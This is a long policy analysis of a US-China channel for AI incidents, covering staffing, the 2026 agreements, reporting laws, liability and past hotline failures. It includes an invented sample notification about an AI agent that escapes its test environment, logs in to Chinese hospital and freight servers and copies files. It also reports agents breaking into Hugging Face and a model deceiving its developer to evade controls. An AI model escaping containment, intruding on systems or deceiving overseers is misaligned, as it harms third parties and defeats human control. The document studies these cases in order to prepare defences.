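The line also needs staff at all hours. Beijing is twelve or thirteen hours ahead of Washington, depending on the season, so a message sent from either capital at ten in the morning reaches the other late in the evening. Keeping one seat filled for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for illness and holidays. A desk that needs both an engineer and a diplomat who speaks the other language takes roughly twice as many. Triolo expects dedicated technical staff, perhaps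 within the existing safety institutes or a new regulator.

Deciding which agency employs the line's staff may be harder than paying for them. Elmgren and Koh suggest that the State Department lead on the American side, supported by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models and deals with the companies that make them. They base this pairing on the Nuclear Risk Reduction Center, which has a State Department official as director and a senior military officer as deputy. On the Chinese side, they suggest that the foreign ministry work with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, which they think could also take the lead. But Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* counts nine American bodies with some part in governing advanced AI, none of which is clearly responsible for evaluating models or for talking with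 a rival about reducing risks. It describes a similar problem in China. A notification could reach the wrong agency first in either capital.

Most messages, but not all, should stay with the technical staff. Elmgren and Koh like the Chinese internet regulator partly because it could pass a notification to experts without first sending it up the political hierarchy. But Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that communication should quickly reach both leaders if an incident affects nuclear command systems or similarly critical infrastructure. The two governments could write a short list of such systems in advance. Without one, a duty officer deciding at night whether to wake a president would have a strong incentive to wait for better information.

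Triolo thinks the channel's survival depends on how well it protects sensitive information, and the memo recommends that reports be voluntary, confidential and free of penalties. A government that admits to a flaw in a widely used model also shows its rival how to attack everyone who uses it. But the recipient has to tell hospitals and banks enough to protect themselves, and they may leak the information. Companies will also worry about confidentiality, especially where disclosure is unusual. American Security Project's *AI Threat Reporting Practices in the U.S. and China* (2025) reviewed thirty companies and found that 60% of the American ones and none of the Chinese ones published detailed information on new risks from their products.

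### A sample notification

The agents Triolo has in mind already exist. VOA reports that nearly 700 of them, built with OpenAI models, broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise. Australia later reported an OpenAI agent in a government health data portal, according to VOA. The invented message below shows what an American desk might send to a Chinese one after a similar event.

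| Field | Text |
|---|---|
| Reference | 2027-003. First notice, provisional. |
| Sent | 9 March, 06:40 UTC (01:40 in Washington, 14:40 in Beijing) |
| Event | An AI agent left its test environment at a US company and logged in to computers in China without permission. |
| Timeline | First outside connection at 02:15 UTC. The company stopped the agent at 05:20 and told us at 05:50. |
| Systems | Eleven servers. They appear to belong to a freight company in Ningbo and a hospital in Wuhan. Addresses attached. |
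| Actions | The agent used passwords it had found online, copied files and created two user accounts. Account names attached. We have no sign that it changed or deleted anything. |
| Responsibility | No US government body ordered this activity or knew of it beforehand. |
| Unknown | How the agent got out. Whether it left copies running elsewhere. Whether it reached systems that are missing from our list. |
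| Request | Please disable the two accounts, keep the logs, and tell us whether you see any activity after 05:20. |
| Acknowledgement | Please send this reference and the name of your duty officer by 07:10 UTC. |
| Next update | 08:40 UTC, or at once if the agent becomes active again. |
| Handling | For officials and for staff who protect the listed systems. Please consult us before publishing. |
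| Authentication | Today's code follows by the second route. |

The Chinese desk can check much of this without trusting the sender. It can look for the two accounts on the hospital's servers and see whether the activity stopped at 05:20. It cannot check the statement about responsibility, which its leaders will care about most. Elmgren and Koh say their channel is not meant for attribution, so a strict lawyer might delete that statement. A better rule would let each government speak about its own conduct but not accuse anyone else.

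The message does not name the company or the model. This protects a commercial secret but may hinder the hospital's engineers, who could search for leftover copies more easily if they knew how this model tends to behave. A second message could supply that detail once the Chinese side has replied.

Even a good line can remove little of the delay in this timeline. The message arrived four hours and 25 minutes after the first intrusion. The company took just over three hours to stop its agent and another half an hour to tell the government, and the desk took 50 minutes to write and send its notice. If no law or habit had made the company report, the desk would have had nothing to send, which is why Triolo thinks both countries first need domestic rules for reporting serious incidents.

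### From the 2023 summit to the September agreement

Washington and Beijing promised to set up a channel on AI almost three years after promising to talk about it. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on official talks at a summit in November 2023, where, according to Ruhl, both also spoke of the need to avoid misunderstandings. Their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Camp and Bachman, of the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, call the results modest. The main advance came in November 2024, when the two presidents agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. That commitment covered each country's own forces and did not give either government a contact in the other. By April 2025, the new Trump administration had not indicated whether it would continue the talks.

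Talks between the US and China on AI resumed around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Elmgren and Koh report that China's foreign ministry announced a dialogue between the governments, and that the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a protocol to keep powerful models away from non-state groups. The two sides also discussed notifying each other of AI incidents that reach the level of national security, according to Infostart's Hungarian report *Az Egyesült Államok és Kína közvetlen kommunikációs csatornát hoz létre MI-incidensekre* (2026).

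The first session of the dialogue took place during trade talks in New York and Washington from 20 to 23 September. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, says that Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng set it up as leaders of the two trade teams. Sheehan, in *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, considers Vice Premier He the most logical counterpart for Bessent but thinks the internet regulator should discuss the testing of advanced models. Choosing trade negotiators gives the dialogue senior backing but also ties it to the two governments' constant disputes over tariffs and chips.

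Trump and Xi then announced the channel at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. The White House published its text on 25 September, and China's State Council published its own a day later. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. In each, the two countries set up a dialogue on risks and benefits and agree to a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text has "SI incidents" where the Chinese one has "AI incidents", and it sets the next exchange for "by November 2026" rather than "in November 2026".

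The two governments disagree on what to call the technology. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence". Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it respected the American wording, and kept its own. Since the American term means AI here, the disagreement should not harm an alert line as long as the officials who write the triggers specify which systems the triggers cover. Otherwise, an official who took "super intelligence" literally might conclude that an ordinary chatbot agent in a hospital network did not count.

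### What each government wants

Xi said in Washington that AI development should always remain under human control. A few days later, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun called the AI dialogue with the United States an "important pathway" towards AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that China wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance* reports these aims alongside Bessent's narrower ones. He wanted protocols for uncontrollable agents and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups.

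Trump wanted less than either. Before the September summit he wrote that AI would be a big topic but he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and claimed that China agreed, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). He has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation", which is hard to reconcile with a central role for the UN. Neither government has to give way on this to set up an alert line, because both would want to hear about a runaway agent. They would disagree if Beijing tried to expand the channel to include shared rules, or to bring other countries into it through the UN.

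Bessent set out the American position in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command. He also confirmed that they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents, but he gave no threshold more specific than "serious".

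### Shenzhen and the gaps that remained

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, days after Washington had further restricted China's access to advanced chips. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI. The United States had not yet published its own account when The Straits Times ran *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Trump told reporters that safeguards "at least on a minimal basis" would be positive. When asked what that meant, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to the Czech report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil* from iDNES.cz.

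A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that no major military operation should start without human involvement, as AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. This would go well beyond the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no such agreement in any written statement released after the talks. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. Bessent may have described a real conversation accurately, but without a text, a Chinese officer and an American one could each believe they were keeping to the agreement while acting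 quite differently.

The incident channel's text is one sentence long in each version. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) noted in September that the White House had given no starting date and had not said which incidents would justify a message or what information each side would share. Arab48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق"* (2026) observed that the White House had not named the agencies that would run the channel or explained how it would operate. The published reports on Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit did not supply these details. By 28 November 2026, neither government had publicly stated the triggers, named the operators, set a response time, or explained what companies would have to do. The governments may have settled some of this in private, and a working line can keep its phone numbers secret, but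 companies cannot follow a reporting threshold they have not been told about.

The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time in 2026. AI will compete for attention there with tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can bear, according to VOA. Others in the same report would count even an exchange of information about recent incidents as progress. The two governments could do that without a treaty or new institution, and each would at least learn what kind of event the other considers worth reporting.

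## The case for binding duties and technical safeguards first

In the sample notification, the American desk could warn Beijing only because a company had reported its own runaway agent, and it could say the intrusion seemed to be over only because the company had already stopped the agent. Before building any channel, people who want binding duties and technical safeguards first would make sure that companies must report such incidents and can stop their agents.

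WannaCry, which Wilkinson and colleagues use to show the value of informal contacts between experts, also supports this view. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw in March 2017, two months before the ransomware struck, but many organisations, including Britain's National Health Service, had not installed it. The spread ended when an independent researcher bought a domain name that the ransomware tried to reach before infecting a machine, stopping if it got an answer. The attack cost the health service £92 million, and a rule forcing hospitals to install urgent patches within a month might have saved much of that.

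### Agreements drafted before the crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues do not expect governments to sign a strong treaty on AI now. The United States sees no reason to constrain its industry through international agreements, and China will not let outsiders inspect model weights and training. Wilkinson and colleagues still propose that diplomats draft agreements and keep them ready. Their model is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down a group of gases, HFCs, under the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer. An American-led draft existed years before enough governments wanted it, so governments could agree quickly once support was sufficient.

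A draft on AI would fix the scope, the main obligations and the wording, and leave the rest in modules that governments could combine to suit the crisis. It might also list "red lines", such as using AI to design biological weapons, that would trigger a duty to report threats. Wilkinson and colleagues would postpone the hardest questions about enforcement, cost-sharing and limits on sovereignty until governments approve the text. Those questions are the most likely to make a treaty fail, so the draft would be less finished than it looks. The Kigali negotiators also knew which gases they were dealing with, whereas a draft on AI has to cover models that nobody has built yet.

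Some of the programme needs no treaty. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, could extend its crisis arrangements to shocks caused by AI, and the UN's technology office could write protocols for cross-border incidents. At home, governments could give themselves emergency powers that take effect automatically when an event meets set conditions. Officials could then temporarily restrict an AI system and demand data about it. An automatic trigger would have spared the officials in the European exercises their long debate over whether they were in a crisis. But an attacker able to fake the conditions could make a government restrict its own services.

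### Ways to stop a system

Wilkinson and colleagues say developers should build two tools into their systems. A circuit breaker interrupts particular outputs, such as an answer that would remove an obstacle to a chemical attack, and leaves the rest of the service running. A kill switch pauses or shuts down the whole system. They also want companies to agree in advance on when to use these tools and when to release patches that fix a fault so the service can resume.

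In the blackout scenario from New Delhi, a circuit breaker might not help, because each command to the electricity grid could look normal by itself. A kill switch would stop the commands, but country A depends on the software, so it needs a manual replacement ready before anyone can safely use the switch.

These tools work only on systems that someone controls. Washington could cut off access to a frontier model with an export control in 2026 because a company controlled that access. In the European exercises, the second model had openly available weights, and no company can recall the copies people have downloaded. Wilkinson and colleagues suggest investing in chips that report how their owners use them, but admit that such chips do not exist at scale. Until they do, the main defence against a dangerous open model is to warn its likely victims, and governments need contacts to do that.

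### Whether a crisis would produce agreement

Wilkinson and colleagues argue that a crisis may produce a deal where summits have not. A visible disaster can leave governments worse off doing nothing than cooperating, weaken the people who normally block a deal, and briefly concentrate authority in a few hands. This opportunity lasts only until attention moves elsewhere, and governments tend to use whatever institutions and drafts they already have, so preparation matters.

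The 2007–08 financial crisis is their best example. It hurt all the major economies at once, regulators understood how it spread, and central banks and finance ministries already had the means to act. The G20 became the main forum for economic coordination, and governments agreed on new capital rules for banks. COVID-19 is their counterexample. Its official death toll is more than seven million, but it led to few lasting arrangements for international cooperation because governments disputed where the virus came from, treated expertise as partisan and blamed each other.

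By these criteria, many AI crises would be more like COVID-19. An agent that escapes from an American company and damages Chinese hospitals harms the two countries unequally, has a disputed cause, and gives each government someone to blame. A simultaneous failure of the main AI providers would be more like the financial crisis. Three cases chosen for their variety also cannot show how often a crisis leads to agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues themselves call their plan "explicitly second-best". An agreement signed after the first crisis would not help that crisis's victims.

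### Deciding what counts as an emergency

A draft agreement or emergency power must define the event that activates it. In *The World Is Not Prepared for an AI Emergency*, Jon Truby, who bases his proposals on disaster law, would reserve the term "AI emergency" for exceptional events in which AI's development, use or malfunction threatens serious harm across borders and which no country can handle alone. The definition would also cover events in which officials only suspect that AI played a part. He points out that an AI emergency may at first look like an ordinary outage, and that its cause may never be proven.

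Including suspected cases lets governments act early, but officials could suspect AI in almost any large outage, so the definition needs Truby's accompanying severity scale to keep the number of alerts manageable. The capacity test is also ambiguous. If it refers to the country harmed, a small state could declare an emergency over an attack that a large one would handle in a day, but if it refers to every country, that small state might get no help. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an earlier study of the American federal government, defined preparedness in national terms, as the ability to detect and prepare for urgent national security threats relating to AI.

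Truby proposes that governments name a global coordinator who can quickly convene experts, police and disaster specialists. Countries and companies would exchange essential information within minutes, and officials would have authenticated radio as a backup. The plan would list containment measures, such as slowing risky AI services or switching infrastructure to manual control. He would put the system under the United Nations so that countries outside the rival alliances could take part and get technical help.

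According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, Truby calls in a second article for a single authorised channel for communication and containment. One channel would reduce contradictory messages, but if it failed or a major power refused to use it, governments would have to improvise. Trump's hostility to "globalist regulation" makes a refusal likely. In *We can’t wait for an AI crisis before taking action*, Chesterman and Hall (2026) also want an international agency, but would let a coalition of willing states, scientific institutions and companies start it because they think waiting for every country to agree would lead to paralysis. Their version could begin sooner, though it might not include the governments whose companies build the most powerful models.

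### What developers must report now

The Future Society, an AI policy non-profit, lists California, New York and the EU as the three jurisdictions that require AI incident reports. New York's law does not take effect until January 2027. China has no equivalent law specifically for AI developers, but its general rules on cybersecurity incidents apply to companies that operate networks. The table is current as of late November 2026.

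| Law | Who receives the report | Deadline | Does the report go abroad? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for the most powerful general-purpose models (since August 2025) | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under a voluntary code | No duty to tell governments outside the EU |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems (postponed to December 2027 and August 2028) | The market regulator of the country where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | The national authority must tell the Commission, but nobody has to tell governments outside the EU |
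| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | The state's Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state may pass it to the federal government; the law does not mention foreign ones |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | No duty to tell foreign governments |
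| China's cybersecurity incident rules (since November 2025) | Sector regulators and police for critical infrastructure; the provincial internet regulator for most other operators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure; 4 hours for most other operators | No duty to tell foreign governments |

None of these laws requires the recipient of a report to pass it to a government on another continent. European law partly gets round this, because an American developer that offers a powerful model in Europe must itself report serious incidents to Brussels. But the duty may not cover a model that the developer is still testing in-house, and it doesn't require reports to Jakarta or Nairobi. The American state laws are also politically insecure. Wilkinson and colleagues note that Trump has tried to stop individual states from regulating AI.

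Most of the deadlines are far too long for a crisis. In the forged-speech example, a cabinet decided after four hours whether to send troops, so a report arriving after 15 days would help mainly with the inquiry. China's deadlines are short enough, but its preparations for AI are incomplete. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes how the authorities are extending the country's emergency framework of prevention, warning, response and recovery to advanced AI, though the mechanisms for prevention and warning are still under development. The paper suggests borrowing from AI companies' safety policies, which call for testing models for dangerous capabilities before release and planning measures for each level of risk.

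Developers may not have to report some dangerous incidents. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, find that the EU and California laws mostly require reports only after harm has occurred. On their reading, the theft of a model's weights must be reported under the California law only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The only trigger in that law that clearly requires no harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. The agent in the sample notification broke into two organisations and copied files but apparently damaged nothing, so its developer might not have had to report the incident in California. The EU's voluntary code is stricter on one point, asking developers to report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of weights, within five days.

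Gomez and colleagues also tested the eight criteria behind Gomez and Machado's framework on ten incidents. They found that five would go to an international response, two would trigger a lower-level alert and three would be discarded. The criteria worked well on a sudden, severe event such as a state-sponsored espionage campaign, but gradual harms were harder to catch. At its peak, the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, none of which would have crossed a high threshold by itself. The framework caught them by grouping incidents with a common cause, as the EU already requires of banks that suffer related computer failures. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the California law groups incidents this way in practice.

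Grouping doesn't solve continuous harm, such as the mental health risks of chatbots. If such harm crosses borders constantly, a simple trigger would send alerts either continuously or never. Gomez and colleagues suggest measuring a normal level and reporting abnormal rises, as banks do with fraud losses. This would help regulators watch for slow damage, but governments would first need companies to count the same things in the same way.

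### Who must warn, and who pays

No treaty specifically requires a government to warn its neighbours about a dangerous AI system, though one does for nuclear accidents. General international law imposes a weaker duty, that a state may not knowingly let others use its territory to violate the rights of another state. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible for failing to warn ships of mines in its waters, because Albania must have known about them. A government that knew an AI agent on its territory was breaking into the computer systems of foreign hospitals would struggle to justify not warning the countries affected.

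A government that does not make its companies report can often say truthfully that it did not know. Under international law, states are also expected to exercise due diligence, meaning reasonable care to prevent serious harm to others, but nobody has settled what reasonable care requires for AI. The UN's International Law Commission went further in 2001 with draft articles under which a state must notify others of an emergency without delay. The articles never became a treaty, and they cover only harm with physical consequences, so they would fit a blackout much better than a forged speech or a stock market crash. Supporters of binding duties see this as a strong reason to start with domestic reporting laws, because those laws remove the excuse of ignorance.

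Compensation is no clearer. A victim has to find the right court, work out which country's law applies, and prove which of several companies caused the harm, often without access to the model. Tran looks to nuclear power for an alternative. Under the Paris Convention, the operator of a reactor is liable without proof of fault. Its insurance covers at least the first €700 million, the state provides at least another €500 million, and the member states together provide at least €300 million more. Victims therefore know whom to claim from, and they do not depend on one company's assets after a very large accident.

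AI has no obvious equivalent of the reactor operator. In Tran's Southeast Asian example, the small firm that deployed the medical chatbot would probably go bankrupt if it had to pay for all the damage, while making the American developer pay would hold it liable for changes that strangers had made to its open model. Tran also describes the international schemes that paid people injured by COVID-19 vaccines without requiring proof of fault. Those schemes protected producers for the sake of public health, but a similar fund for AI could leave taxpayers covering the losses while companies keep the profits. Rivalry is another obstacle, since China stayed outside both main nuclear liability systems and might do the same with AI.

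These rules would affect what people say in a crisis. A company that pays only if somebody proves it was at fault has a reason to admit very little in the first hours. Liability without fault weakens that reason, because the company owes the money whatever it admits, though it may still fear for its reputation. The drawback, as Tran notes of the nuclear conventions, is that negligent people other than the operator may escape responsibility.

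### The reply, and the competition for staff

Against this programme, supporters of contacts can quote Wilkinson and colleagues, who think binding global measures to stop autonomous systems from escalating a crisis are "decades away at best". Domestic laws come faster, but the EU negotiated its AI Act for years and then postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Rules also miss cases, as Gomez and colleagues' results show. Even their own criteria excluded an alleged plot involving the poison ricin. Two engineers who know each other can discuss such a case without first deciding which category it belongs to.

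Somebody also has to read each notification. The Future Society warns that "reporting is not response", and Truby wants every country to name a point of contact who is available at all hours. Duties and contacts therefore complement each other in much of this work. California could amend its law to let the Office of Emergency Services forward urgent reports to named counterparts abroad, which would cost little and give those contacts information they could lawfully share. Engineers who have tested the same model in two countries could also tell legislators which thresholds companies can measure.

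Direct contacts compete with binding duties and technical safeguards less for money than for the few government specialists who can read a model's logs. AI Safety Asia asked for $60,000 for its New Delhi session and the follow-up, while the EU allocated €1 billion to implementing and enforcing the AI Act. Cancelling every such meeting would hardly pay for one technical safeguard. But an evaluator who spends the spring writing a standard for kill switches cannot spend it on joint tests abroad.

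Political attention is scarce too, and advocates of binding duties worry that governments will choose contacts because they are easier to set up than laws. A minister can announce a network of experts within weeks without offending anyone, while a reporting law means a long fight with companies. Digital firms' spending on lobbying in Brussels reached $175 million in 2025, according to Wilkinson and colleagues. A government that wanted to look busy could fund the network and drop the law, leaving the experts with people to call but no assurance that companies would tell them about incidents.

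## Whether a rival government will answer

Reporting laws, duty rosters and friendships between engineers help only if somebody abroad answers, and sceptics think a rival government often won't. A hotline works only if both sides want to talk at the same time. In *Seatbelts for Speeders*, Freeman and McFarland (2026), two American specialists on China, argue that Beijing rarely wants to talk in a crisis. They list calls that Beijing ignored or refused from 1999 to 2023 and advise Washington not to rely on its lines to Beijing in an emergency.

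Washington and Beijing already had a presidential hotline and a military line, the Defense Telephone Link, when they added a line for cybercrime in 2016. The military line dates from 2008 and has carried video since 2015. Each side has 48 hours to answer a request for a call on it, but according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline* (2023), senior officials can talk at once if both want to.

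American officials and scholars explain the silence partly by how China makes decisions. An American commander may be able to take a call on his own judgement, but a Chinese general has to wait until the leadership has consulted the relevant parts of the party and state and settled on a position. Freeman and McFarland think that this can take days or longer, and that a junior official who spoke to a foreign government before then could be accused of being under foreign influence. Americans also say that China suspects hotlines exist to excuse risky American conduct. Ely Ratner, then an assistant secretary of defense, told the Senate in 2023 that Beijing opens and closes its channels to show pleasure or displeasure.

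### The Chinese argument

Tang Jiaxuan, who was China's foreign minister when an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter, tells the story differently in *Remembering the 2001 Airplane Incident Between China and the United States* (2009). He writes that American aircraft had been spying along China's coast since the founding of the People's Republic, and that they came more often and closer from the second half of 2000. China had protested many times through many channels, but the flights continued. By his account, Washington had been ignoring Chinese messages for years before Beijing was slow to answer an American one.

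In Beijing's view, a hotline helps the side that takes the risks. If a call can make a collision less dangerous, the United States can send more aircraft at less risk. Freeman and McFarland take their title from this complaint, which compares hotlines to seatbelts that encourage drivers to speed. Agreed rules for such encounters would also suggest that the American flights were legitimate. Beijing would rather remove what it considers the root cause, Washington's refusal to accept China's political system and respect its "core interests".

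China is also the weaker military power. Hu Bo of Peking University argues that the Soviet Union could build crisis lines with the United States because their forces were balanced, and that China can't act as openly while its forces are weaker. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University argues that Beijing puts secrecy and its ability to retaliate ahead of reassurance. *US-China war risks grow as Beijing sees little point in talking*, an opinion article in the South China Morning Post, also describes a suspicion that Washington asks for high-level talks to calm its allies and make China look unreasonable.

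Part of this argument is persuasive. Americans have also ignored a rival's messages. In 1950 Washington received indirect warnings that China would enter the Korean War and failed to check whether to take them seriously, with calamitous results. But the argument fits the 2023 balloon incident badly, because that time the aircraft far from home was Chinese. It also gives a better reason for refusing to discuss deliberate American conduct than for refusing to discuss an accident. Freeman and McFarland add a less flattering motive. Chinese strategists write about crises as opportunities to show resolve and gain leverage, and an early, reassuring call would give up some of that opportunity.

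### Six crises

The table covers five kinds of line or contact, from a teleprinter link to an ambassador's telephone.

| Crisis | Who called | The answer | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-Day War, 5 June 1967 | The Soviet premier wrote to the US president | One hour | Each leader learned that the other wanted a quick end to the war |
| Bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade, 8 May 1999 | The US president asked to speak to China's | Five or six days | The American repeated his apology and promised an investigation |
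| Aircraft collision near Hainan, 1 April 2001 | The US ambassador rang China's foreign ministry | 10 to 12 hours | Negotiations began, and the American crew went home after 11 days |
| Russian interference in the US election, 2016 | Washington warned Moscow by several routes | Moscow sent four messages back on the cyber line | Moscow denied the American evidence |
| Chinese balloon over the US, 4 February 2023 | The US defense secretary rang China's defence minister | Refused | Nothing |
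| Fighting between India and Pakistan, 10 May 2025 | Pakistan's head of military operations rang India's | About three hours | Both agreed to stop firing that afternoon |

A long silence can mean that the people who received the call had no authority to answer, that their leaders did not want to, or that the two sides disagreed about what the call was for. Most of these crises involved more than one of these causes.

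### Officials who could not answer

The first hours after the 2001 collision are the clearest example of officials without authority. By the Chinese account, the aircraft collided at 9:07 on a Sunday morning. Joseph Prueher, the American ambassador and a retired admiral, told The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026) that the foreign ministry would not take his calls and did not summon him until about nine that evening. Darryl Johnson, who handled the crisis at the State Department, puts the meeting at seven in his oral history, ADST's *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016). He heard later that most senior Chinese leaders had been out of town planting trees for Arbor Day. The Chinese government apparently had nothing like the State Department's operations centre, which is always staffed.

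Beijing also did not know what had happened. Dennis Blair, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, learned at a seminar some years later that the capital had received five different reports from Hainan, including separate ones from the navy, the army, the governor and the senior party official. Chinese participants told him they hadn't worked out what to do. Anyone who had answered Prueher's first call could have told him very little.

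Getting answers remained difficult after talks began. The foreign ministry said American officials could see the crew on the second day, but the military kept them waiting until late on the third. Johnson concluded that the ministry's promises did not necessarily bind the armed forces. He also says the process almost stopped when President Jiang Zemin left for Latin America, because the leadership had not delegated the matter. Tang Jiaxuan remembers instead that Jiang put his deputy Hu Jintao in charge and told Tang to take personal responsibility. Both accounts may be right if Hu and Tang had the authority to press China's demands but not to accept less. The two sides agreed on a text within about two days of Jiang's return.

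Prueher had prepared for this kind of obstruction. Well before the crisis, an aide to Jiang had told him that the foreign ministry would not always present his views as he would like, and had named two men close to the president, a banker and a party official. Prueher had tea with each of them. In April 2001, when he thought his messages were getting distorted, he went around the ministry through these two contacts. This is good evidence that acquaintances can provide a second route to a leader, though the crew still spent 11 days in custody. Prueher doubts this would be as easy under Xi Jinping.

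Blair had a less encouraging experience with a working-level contact. A few weeks before the collision, he had the American defence attaché warn the Chinese military that its pilots were flying dangerously close and somebody would get hurt. The attaché delivered the warning at a meeting, but Blair never found out whether anyone there passed it on.

Even a junior operator can block a hotline call. During the border clashes of 1969, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, tried to reach Mao Zedong over a hotline between Moscow and Beijing. The Chinese operator called him a revisionist and refused to connect him. Premier Zhou Enlai later told Richard Nixon that the operator had acted without orders. The Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999) recounts the episode from declassified files.

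### Leaders who did not want to answer

In 1999 China's president, Jiang Zemin, could have answered Bill Clinton's request to talk but did not. NATO bombs had hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade early on 8 May, Beijing time, killing three journalists. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that it was a mistake and to ask for help in restraining the crowds who had trapped the American ambassador, James Sasser, in his embassy. He asked Beijing for a conversation that weekend and got no reply. On Monday a White House spokesman said that the next move would be Jiang's. The same day, Jiang spoke to Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, over the hotline between their capitals.

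Jiang refused the call, but his officials kept talking. The Chinese foreign ministry's *Strong Protest by the Chinese Government Against The Bombing* records that a vice foreign minister met Sasser on the afternoon of the bombing. Two days later Tang Jiaxuan presented Sasser with demands for a public apology, a full investigation, a published report and punishment of those responsible. Jiang addressed a rally on 13 May. His ambassador then told Clinton that Jiang was ready to talk, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Clinton Calls Kosovo Crisis ‘Crucial Test’*, and the two presidents spoke on the night of 14 May. Jiang probably delayed the conversation so that he could first put his demands on record and speak to his own public.

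The call changed little. *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports that Clinton expressed regret and promised to find out the truth, and that Jiang repeated China's position. When an American envoy delivered the findings in June, Beijing rejected them. The governments agreed in July on $4.5 million for the dead and wounded, and in December on $28 million for the building.

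Lower-level contacts had already dealt with the most urgent problem, the safety of American diplomats, which Clinton had wanted Jiang's help with. By Monday, four days before Clinton reached Jiang, the White House said that the embassy was much calmer, that staff could come and go, and that officials in Beijing and in local governments had promised to protect the diplomats.

China's refusal in 2023 was more complete. Within hours of an American fighter shooting down the Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his counterpart, Wei Fenghe, who declined. Five days later, Wei's ministry said the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for dialogue and had seriously violated international norms. The United States had also cut back contact by cancelling its secretary of state's visit to Beijing after the balloon appeared. Both governments were withholding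 contact to show how angry they were.

### Calls that meant different things

The governments also disagreed about what counted as a failure to answer. In March 2009 Chinese vessels surrounded an American surveillance ship in the South China Sea. Kristen Gunness, then an adviser to the head of the US Navy, told Fortune that the Americans called and nobody answered. Officials from the two militaries spoke about 24 hours later. The Americans considered this delay dangerous, but the 2008 agreement allowed 48 hours.

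Washington and Beijing also disagreed about the purpose of a call. In late 2020, American officials learned that the Chinese military feared a surprise attack before the presidential election. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, used the Defense Telephone Link to tell his counterpart that none was coming, and according to Ruhl he added that he would call ahead if that changed. Freeman and McFarland compare this successful call with the 2023 balloon incident. In 2020, Beijing welcomed a call about an attack it thought might be imminent. It faced no such threat in 2023, but Washington believed that the two militaries had set up the link for such incidents.

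Prueher ran into the same disagreement in 2001, although he knew more about aircraft than the diplomats across the table. When they claimed that the American plane had rammed the fighter, he answered that a slow propeller plane could not have overtaken a jet. They eventually backed away from the claim, but Tang Jiaxuan told him it was wrong to treat the matter as "purely technical", because for China it concerned sovereignty and years of surveillance. Prueher says he wasted two days on the question of fault, until Ken Lieberthal, a visiting China scholar, persuaded him that Beijing would never admit blame. The negotiations then moved to wording. The Americans said they were sorry for the pilot's death and sorry that the base had not received the distress call. Tang's linguists concluded that "sorry" between governments was an apology, while Washington maintained that it was not.

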